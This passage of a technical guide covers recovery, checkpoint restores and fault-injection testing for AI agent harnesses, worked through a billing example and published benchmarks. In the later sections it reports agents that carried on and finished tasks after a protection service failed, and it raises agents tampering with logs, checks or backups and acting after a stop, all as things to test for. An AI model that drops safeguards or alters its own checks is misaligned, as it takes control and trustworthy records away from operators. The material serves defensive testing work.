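| Different choice on replay | 228 | 276 | 220 | 275 | 175 | 67.7% |
| Forgotten outside effect | 17 | 7 | 11 | 4 | 1 | 2.3% |

The framework columns count runs out of 347. A run counted if the mismatch involved anything that could change the task's outcome, so the figures measure exposure, not harm. They also depend on when each framework takes its checkpoints, and Wu and colleagues warn against reading them as a security ranking. The 2.3% figure is low because few of the benchmark tasks use outside services, unlike the 96 workflows the same team built to test the order in which actions are taken and recorded.

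#### Why whole-environment snapshots removed two failures

E2B had no cases in which a checkpoint omitted state or combined parts saved at different times. It pauses the sandbox and saves all files and memory together, so the checkpoint includes everything in the sandbox and nothing there can change during the save.

This protection covers only what is inside the sandbox. The layout recommended earlier keeps the harness and the conversation outside it, so a sandbox snapshot wouldn't include them. Both failures could then happen again, unless the harness stores each snapshot's identifier with the conversation from the same step and always restores the snapshot and conversation together.

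A larger snapshot doesn't help with the other three failures. Half of the E2B runs made a different choice on replay. Wu and colleagues found that replays diverged most when the saved state left the next step open, for example by not recording the order of work or what counts as success. Saving the plan from step 10 and the list of final checks with every checkpoint would help the billing job. A failed test result also has to survive the rollback, because a test that picks its cases at random may miss the same fault on a second run.

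### Requests that change after a restore

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains why a restored agent can repeat the $500 transfer described earlier. Frameworks advise developers to make outside calls safe to retry, assuming that a retry is identical to the first attempt. That is true for ordinary programs, but a restored model writes its request again and may change it. A temperature of 0 doesn't guarantee an identical request, because rounding in the calculations can still change the output.

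They tested this with Claude Code running a 32-billion-parameter open model and a simulated bank. The customer paid twice in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of the 10 without one. The checkpoint was always just before the payment, so the test shows how the fault works but not how often it occurs. They also found reports of related problems, such as tools running twice after a resume, for all 12 frameworks they surveyed.

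A restored run can also reuse an approval, as in the LangGraph invoice case, because its saved state doesn't record that the approval was used. In the ACRFence tests, a service that checked only the signature on a single-use token accepted a used token both times. A service that kept a list of used tokens rejected every reuse.

The proposed remedy, also called ACRFence, is a relay between the agent and its tools that records every irreversible call. After a restore, a small language model would compare each new call with the record, ignoring details such as timestamps but not meaningful ones such as the recipient and the amount.

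- If the new call means the same as an earlier one, the relay returns the recorded reply and sends nothing.
- If it differs, the relay blocks it, shows the agent the earlier call and requires it to declare a new branch of work.
- If it would reuse a spent credential, the relay tells the agent before the attempt.

Zheng, Yang and colleagues haven't built it, and they note that the comparing model could misjudge a call or be tricked. For a few important tools, an operator can get most of the benefit with fixed rules. In the billing job, the harness could build the idempotency key from the customer and the renewal period, so a rewritten request gets the same key as the original. Two genuine charges of the same amount would have different keys because they cover different periods.

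### Renewing approvals, credentials and dates

A restored run shouldn't automatically ask for every approval again. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that buys one laptop for a school. The school approves one purchase, and the agent authorises payment to one supplier, then returns to an earlier checkpoint to compare another. A system that had only the restored files might ask for the same approval twice or pay both suppliers.

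Their solution is a record that the agent can't edit and that a restore doesn't change. A repeated approval call then returns the approval already on record, and the purchasing rules block the second payment. They also prove that storing every call and approval isn't enough, because the text of a request doesn't show whether "approve purchase 42" is a repeat or a new decision. The record must also show which calls refer to the same action. They built a checker for such rules, but someone has to write the policy and the permitted order of work beforehand.

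For a single approved payment, the cases are few enough to list.

| What the log shows about the approved payment | What the restored agent requests | What the harness does |
|---|---|---|
| It went through | The same payment | Returns the recorded result |
| It went through | A different customer or amount | Asks for a new approval |
| It never started | The same payment | Uses the existing approval, if it hasn't expired and the customer's record hasn't changed |
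| Its outcome is unknown | Either | Settles the first payment before anything else |

The reservation in the billing job went through, but for the wrong date. The harness released it, which used up the approval, so the corrected renewal needs a new one.

Credentials should never be restored from a checkpoint. *ACRFence* cites a bug report in which a single-use token reappeared after someone restored a snapshot of Vault, a widely used program for storing secrets. The broker should issue new tokens for the resumed run and cancel the old ones. When someone starts a new branch from a checkpoint in Agent libOS, the system drops expired, withdrawn and limited-use permissions. It also discards any actions the model had requested that had not yet run, so the agent has to choose them again.

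Time-dependent facts are easier to miss because they appear in ordinary words. Wu and colleagues found 1,357 phrases in their runs whose meaning depended on when the agent read them, including "now" 222 times and "current state" 178 times. If the billing agent's plan mentions "renewals due this week" and the run resumes the following Monday, the phrase refers to different customers. The harness should have the agent write dates, version numbers and customer numbers into its plan, and add the current date and time to the context after every restore.

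### Keeping changes that other people made

Restoring a checkpoint reverts everything it covers, including changes other people have made since. Suppose a colleague adds five test customers to the staging database after step 28. Restoring the snapshot from before step 25 removes those customers along with the agent's migration. Replit's guide likewise described its rollback as discarding every change made after the checkpoint.

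Operators usually want selective undo. *Baseline* (2025), a paper on versioning data, defines this as the state that would have resulted if one operation had never happened but all the later ones had.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) compared three ways of undoing an agent's edit to a text file after someone else had edited it too. Each case gave the same result with all four versions of the file.

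| Method | Later edit in another paragraph | Later edit on the same line |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the whole old file | Erases the other person's work | Erases the other person's work |
| Restore only if nobody has changed the file since the agent did | Leaves the file for a person to resolve | Leaves the file for a person to resolve |
| Three-way merge | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the other | Leaves the file for a person to resolve |

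A three-way merge needs copies of the file from before and just after the agent's edit. It compares both with the current file to separate the agent's changes from later ones.

The same tests covered Git and a small database. When a colleague had committed work after the agent, the usual command for undoing the last commit removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's. When the agent had created a table and someone else had added a row to it, deleting the table also deleted the row. The database then matched its original state, so a check that only compared the two would have passed. Undoing the agent's update only if the row still held the agent's value worked better, because it left alone any row that someone had changed since. These cases were small and artificial, and none involved people writing at the same time.

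*EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) ran a larger test on agents that change their own settings and tools. In each of 300 tasks, the system had to undo one change while keeping a valid later one. Restoring a full snapshot never succeeded. Restoring only the values that the first change had touched succeeded in all 300 tasks when the later change was in a different part of the settings, and in 159 when both were in the same part, such as two additions to one list. Undo programs written by a model succeeded in 243 and 131 tasks, respectively.

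The simplest protection is to give the agent its own copy of the code and, if possible, the database, so that a restore doesn't undo anyone else's work. If the staging database has to be shared, the harness should take a second snapshot right after step 28. Any difference between that snapshot and the present state is someone else's change. The harness can reapply those changes after the restore, but should ask a person about any that overlap with the migration.

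### Repeating the checks, then resuming or handing over

Before the agent starts again, the harness compares the restored system with the checkpoint. For the billing job, it would confirm the following:

- The files match the hashes recorded after step 11, and the Git branch points to the same commit.
- The staging database has its old layout and still contains the colleague's five customers.
- None of the agent's earlier programs are running.
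- The payment service lists no reservation for the wrongly charged customer.
- The outbox is empty.

Test results from after step 11 no longer apply, because the code they tested is gone. The comparison with the signed contracts, which exposed the mistake at step 33, now happens when the agent first writes code that uses the dates.

The note for the agent can follow the two-part format for handovers, with facts from the harness and a diagnosis that the agent may question:

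"This message is from the harness. The run has returned to step 11, and the staging database has its old layout. The first attempt reserved $1,200 for a customer whose renewal was not due, and the harness has released it. No emails went out. Step 12 probably used the sign-up date column instead of the renewal date column. Compare five customers' records with their contracts before migrating anything."

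The harness should also check whether the remaining budget can finish the job. By step 33, the first attempt has used 990,000 tokens, and running steps 12 to 40 needs another 870,000. The total of 1.86 million fits within the 2.16 million available before the handover reserve. A second failure at step 33 would bring the total to 1.65 million, and finishing the job would then raise it to 2.52 million. The limits allow three returns, but the budget is enough for only one this late, so the harness should send a second failure at this step straight to a person.

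A person should also take over if an outside effect remains unsettled, if nobody can name a probable cause, if the oldest surviving checkpoint already contains the mistake, or if someone else's changes overlap with the agent's. The harness then leaves the agent stopped and sends the handover with the copies of the failed state and a list of completed stages.

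## Testing recovery before relying on it

A defect in any part of a restore can stay hidden until someone needs to recover. Hapuarachchi (2026), in *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, collected 128 public reports of people using the recovery features of agent harnesses and runtimes in real work. The run recovered fully in 19 reports, partly in 54 and not at all in 45, and the other 10 were unclear. Resuming from a checkpoint worked fully in 1 of 27 reports, and rollback in 1 of 15. When one user of the coding agent Aider undid a bad edit, they also lost their own uncommitted work. A user of Kilo Code, another coding agent, found that reverting undid the main agent's edits but not those of its helper agents.

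Most of these are bug reports, which people write when something breaks, so the numbers are not failure rates. Hapuarachchi also found that harness makers seldom publish measurements of their own recovery features, so operators have to measure these features themselves.

### Fault injection

Fault injection means causing a failure on purpose to see how the system responds. Engineers have long tested hardware and software this way. Netflix popularized the idea with Chaos Monkey, a program that shut down randomly chosen servers in its live service so that engineers had to build software that kept working. Such controlled experiments became known as chaos engineering. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that they are needed because many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for.

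Netflix could test server failures on its live service because other servers took over the failed servers' work. But an agent with a live payment token could charge a real customer during a test, so agent tests should run in a disposable copy of the system with simulated outside services.

The grid below combines six kinds of fault with five moments. Each cell gives the result the billing job should produce. A dash means the fault can't happen at that moment or the test would repeat another one.

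| Fault | Before the change | During the change | After the effect, before its record | After the record | During a restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness process dies | The step runs once | The database returns to its snapshot and the migration repeats | The harness finds the reservation by its key | The next step starts and nothing repeats | The restore starts again from the same checkpoint |
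| Tool returns an error | The harness waits and retries | The harness reads the database before any retry | The harness finds the reservation despite the error | – | The agent stays stopped and a person gets a handover |
| Long delay | The harness waits, within its limits | The time limit ends the call and the outcome counts as unknown | A late reply causes no second reservation | – | The agent stays stopped until the restore ends |
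| Corrupted reply | A comparison with the contract blocks the request | A count of customers exposes the damage | A status query gives the true amount | – | Hashes expose the bad copy and the harness uses an older one |
| Lost confirmation | – | The harness reads the database's real layout | The service lists one reservation | – | The harness confirms the reservation's release before resuming |
| Destructive command | The sandbox or broker refuses it | The snapshot brings the tables back | The event log still holds the key | The checkpoint brings the files back | The backups in the separate account survive |

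Timing matters most in the third column. If the gap between the payment service making the reservation and the harness recording it lasts 50 milliseconds, a crash at a random moment in a two-hour job would land in that gap once in 144,000 tries. The test program therefore has to wait for the service to make the reservation, then kill the harness before it records it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites Legolas, a tool that chooses when to inject a fault based on the state of the system under test. Legolas found 20 previously unknown bugs in six mature distributed systems.

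The tester also has to check that the fault fired, and count only the trials where it did. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) injected some faults into a single tool, and these fired in only 71% to 74% of trials, although the known solution to the task uses that tool. If a fault fires in 71% of trials and the agent fails all of those, counting every trial still gives a success rate of up to 29%.

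A test should also specify how long each fault lasts. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026), which models its faults on incidents from 1,774 code repositories, distinguishes between faults that happen once, faults that come and go, and faults that never end. A harness that retries well should recover from the first two kinds, while a permanent fault tests whether it stops retrying.

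### One test from start to finish

The following test kills the harness at step 30 of the billing job, just after the payment service has reserved the $1,200.

1. The tester writes down the correct end state: one reservation for customer 4417, collected once after the final tests, one email to each customer on the list, and a migrated database with every customer still in it.
2. The test program restores the checkpoint from after step 29 into a disposable sandbox, with a copy of the staging database and a simulated payment service. The simulated service must handle idempotency keys and status queries exactly as the real one does, and it keeps its own record of every request and effect.
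3. The job runs from step 30 to the end without any fault. This is the control run.
4. The job runs again from the same checkpoint. The harness logs the key and sends the request at 14:02:11. One second later the simulated service makes the reservation, and the test program kills the harness before the reply arrives.
5. At 14:02:42, the supervisor, a small program that watches the harness, has heard nothing for 30 seconds. It raises an alarm and starts a new harness.
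6. The new harness reads the log, finds a start with no result, queries the service with the logged key and learns that the reservation exists. It records this, checks the files and database, and resumes at 14:02:55.
7. When the job ends, the test program compares the service's record and the database with the end state from step 1.

As in UndoBench, a pair counts only if its control run succeeds. The final comparison must not rely on the agent's report or the harness's log, since either could be wrong in the same way as the recovery.

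Running the last 11 steps with a live model uses about 330,000 tokens, so 60 pairs of runs would use about 40 million, as much as 33 complete jobs. Replaying recorded model replies uses almost no resources and is enough to test the log, the keys and the restore. Xu (2026) used this method in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* to run 7,513 trials on each of two computers without calling a model. A smaller set of live runs can then test how the model reacts.

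### What to measure

| Measure | How to compute it | In the test above |
|---|---|---|
| Time to notice | Time of the first alarm minus time of the fault | 30 seconds |
| Time to restore | Time when the restored state passes its checks minus time of the alarm | 13 seconds |
| Work lost | Finished steps that the run repeats or discards, and their tokens | None |
| Duplicate effects | Copies of each intended effect beyond the first, added up | 0 |
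| Missing effects | Intended effects with no copy on the service's record | 0 |
| Correct handovers | Runs that stopped with an accurate handover, divided by runs that should have stopped | This run should continue |

If the service's record holds *n*ᵢ copies of intended effect *i*, the number of duplicates is Σ max(*n*ᵢ − 1, 0), and the number of missing effects is the number of effects with *n*ᵢ = 0. Each effect should be counted separately because the total can be correct despite errors, as when the harness emails one customer twice and skips another. Effects that match no intended effect, such as a charge to the wrong customer, need their own count.

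The time to notice a mistake is measured from the step where the agent made it, not from the first symptom. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined failed runs on the Who&When benchmark and found that the median distance from cause to symptom was 6 steps for bad decisions and 8.5 for misread observations. A tester can plant a mistake like the misread column and count the steps until an alarm. Runs with no alarm need a separate line in the results, because leaving them out would make the median time to notice look better than it is.

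Time to restore should be measured until the restored state passes its checks, which may be well after the process is running again. *Airlock* (2026), which tests fault containment in teams of agents, similarly counts only correct replies toward availability in one of its tests.

Stopping a run should also be tested separately. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) sets four conditions for the stopping features of agent frameworks. No action that needs approval may happen while a run waits for a decision, a rejected action must never happen, a resumed run must produce each effect at most once, and no effect may occur after the caller has seen the run stop. Timeouts can break the last condition because a call may continue past its time limit. The test program should therefore keep checking the service's record after the stop, for at least as long as the service may take to process a request.

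#### Why one measure is not enough

Xu's results show that a system can do well on one measure and badly on another. The full version of the system kept a log of actions, sent idempotency keys, queried the target after a crash and sealed its evidence against tampering. Xu compared it with simpler versions and versions missing one part, and counted effects using a record on the receiving side.

| Version | Result after injected faults |
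|---|---|
| Three simpler versions without action log or keys | Repeated effects in 117 of 200 trials each |
| Full version | Repeated effects in 0 of 200 |
| Full version without the action log | No repeated effects, but recovery in only 200 of 300 trials, against 300 of 300 with the log |
| Full version without queries after a crash | No repeated effects, but the outcome stayed unknown in 100 of 100 trials |

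A test that counted only duplicates would have passed the last two versions, even though one often failed to recover and the other never determined what had happened. The full version handled about one-seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one. It also left 75 of 100 trials unresolved when Xu made the evidence file fail, because it marks an action complete only when it has evidence. Stopping there can be correct, so results need three categories: recovered, handed over correctly, and failed. All of Xu's trials ran on one machine at a time against a small test database, so the rates don't transfer to real services.

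An agent can also finish its task after dropping a protection. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) made a protection service fail while agents were working. The model Qwen Plus dropped the protection in 10 to 13 of 36 runs in each of three settings, and agents often finished their tasks anyway. The billing job needs the same test, which it passes if no payment goes out while the broker's policy check is down.

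### How many runs a test needs

If a recovery fails with probability *q* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean result still allows at 95% confidence:

*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

With 60 trials and no failures, *q* is 4.9%. A harness that passed every trial could still charge about one in 20 customers twice when this fault occurs.

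| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

Repeated trials provide less evidence when they aren't independent. Replaying one recorded run 300 times mostly tests the same case 300 times. Xu's result of 0 out of 200 would allow a true rate as high as about 1.5% if the trials were independent, but they used only 42 distinct requests, so the real uncertainty is larger. Varying the customer, the amount, the step and the exact moment of the fault makes each trial more informative.

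Sixty trials in each of the grid's 25 cells add up to 1,500, which is practical with recorded replies. With a live model, testing should start with faults around payments and emails.

Comparing two versions takes many more runs than ruling out frequent failures. An operator needs about 430 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in success rate from 95% to 90%.

### What published tests cover

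*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, both from 2024, on 20 simple tasks such as booking the cheapest flight. The main tests varied the wording of the instructions and injected faults into about one tool call in six. A plain agent loop recovered from 38 of 47 faults (81%), while a design in which the model also reflects on its failures recovered from 35 of 52 (67%). When the instructions were reworded, the success rate fell from 97.5% to 90% for the plain loop and from 96.3% to 86.3% for the design with reflection.

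Gupta also ran each kind of fault by itself 80 times. The agents passed 79 runs with timeouts, 78 with partial replies and 75 with rate limits. Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most harm, but the best and worst results differ by only four runs, which could easily be chance. A more serious limitation is that, for timeouts and rate limits, the program that injects the faults returns an error without running the tool, so nothing has changed and retrying is always safe. ReliabilityBench therefore never tests a lost confirmation.

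AgentChaos, a tool from Tan, Sun and colleagues (ASE 2026), changes the replies an agent gets from its model. Its 65 settings include errors, timeouts, empty or truncated replies, and garbled text. The project's reported tests cover five agent systems with four models. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, a system that passes work through a fixed sequence of agents lost an average of 49 percentage points on short programming problems, while three systems in which agents debate or revise each other's work lost 18 to 24. A coding agent with tools lost less than one point on a harder benchmark.

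Truncated replies did the most harm, and diagnosis methods identified them only 4.3% of the time. The agents usually retried after an obvious error, but passed a truncated reply on as if it were complete.

In AgentChaos's tests, the fixed sequence was the least robust of the four agent systems with all four models, but the ranking of the other three changed with the model. The debating system, for example, was the second most fragile with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the most robust with GPT-5.2. These results support only part of AgentChaos's conclusion that a system's design determines its robustness and that the ranking is the same with every model.

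*AgentCheck* (2026) changes the replies from tools instead. Across five configurations, agents passed 184 of 200 tests in which tools failed, but only 95 of 200 in which tools returned faulty data. This and the truncated replies are good reasons to use more live runs on faults that raise no error than on crashes and timeouts, which the harness can handle with fixed rules.

| Test | Where the faults go in | What it leaves out |
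|---|---|---|
| ReliabilityBench | Tool replies | Lost confirmations, crashes, restores |
| AgentChaos | Model replies | Tool failures, outside effects, restores |
| AgentCheck | Tool replies | Crashes, restores |
| UndoBench | Calls that change an outside service | A fault during a refund, or after the reply but before the next checkpoint; both are in its design but not in its tests |

Combinations of faults are the largest gap in testing. AgentChaos combines faults, and one system lost up to 86 points, but each combination affects the model's reply. In practice, one cause can break several parts at once. A network outage can lose the payment service's confirmation and block the status query that would show whether the payment went through. A full disk can kill the harness and leave the latest checkpoint incomplete. The grid's 25 cells form 300 pairs, too many to test in depth, so an operator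 should pick the pairs that share a likely cause.

### Restore drills and repeated tests

Backups need drills because a backup job can report success for months while saving an empty or incomplete copy. In a drill, someone restores the backup as they would after a real loss, runs the application on the restored copy, and records how long this took and how much recent data was missing. They should follow written instructions, preferably ones someone else wrote. At PocketOS, the newest copy Crane could find was three months old, which a drill would have revealed before the deletion.

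A drill should also assume that whatever destroyed the data attacked the backups. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) compared ways to back up an agent's own state. Every kind of storage survived ordinary corruption, but only storage that the agent couldn't reach survived an attack that also targeted the backups. Restoring from that storage produced identical, working files after all eight attacks tested. Each restore also removed a legitimate update that the researchers had made after the backup, so the drill should still measure lost work when the restore succeeds.

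Test results hold only for the combination of components tested. AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance* recommends fault-injection experiments at least monthly, with written criteria for each scenario that include an acceptable recovery time. Known changes need testing right away, but monthly tests also catch unannounced ones, such as a payment service keeping idempotency keys for a shorter period.

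| What changed | Tests to repeat before the next real job |
|---|---|
| Model or its instructions | Live runs with faulty data, planted mistakes and blocked permissions |
| Harness or framework | The whole grid with recorded replies, then a few live runs |
| A tool or outside service | Every test of that tool, including a lost confirmation |
| Checkpoint or backup settings | Crashes during a save and during a restore, and a restore drill |

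### Acceptance checklist

Operators can ask a supplier or their own team these questions. Each answer needs a test result, not just a configuration setting, and the result should include the date and the versions tested.

| Question | Evidence that answers it |
|---|---|
| Can the agent reach files, addresses or accounts that the job doesn't need? | Refusals logged when a test program inside the sandbox tries each of them |
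| Does a crashed run resume without repeating finished steps? | Logs from crashes at every step of one job |
| Do restored files, conversation and database come from the same moment? | Matching hashes and snapshot identifiers after a restore |
| Do checkpoints go back far enough? | The age of the oldest one, against the longest delay before an alarm for a planted mistake |
| Does a lost confirmation leave exactly one charge? | The payment service's record after at least 59 varied trials without a duplicate |
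| What happens with a service that has no keys or status queries? | A run that stopped and asked a person |
| Can the agent change the log, the checks, the counters or the backups? | Failed attempts made with the agent's own credentials |
| Do the checks catch wrong work that raises no error? | The share of planted mistakes caught, including one that the agent's own tests would accept |
| Do the limits end a hopeless run? | The cost and the recorded reason for stopping on a task that can't be done |
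| Does anything happen after a stop? | Service records with no new effects after the stop |
| Does the agent keep working if a protection fails? | A run with the policy check switched off, in which no payment went out |
| Can someone restore the backups without the usual expert? | The time and the data lost in the latest drill |
| Can a person act on a handover? | A colleague who had not seen the run settled a payment of unknown outcome from the handover alone |
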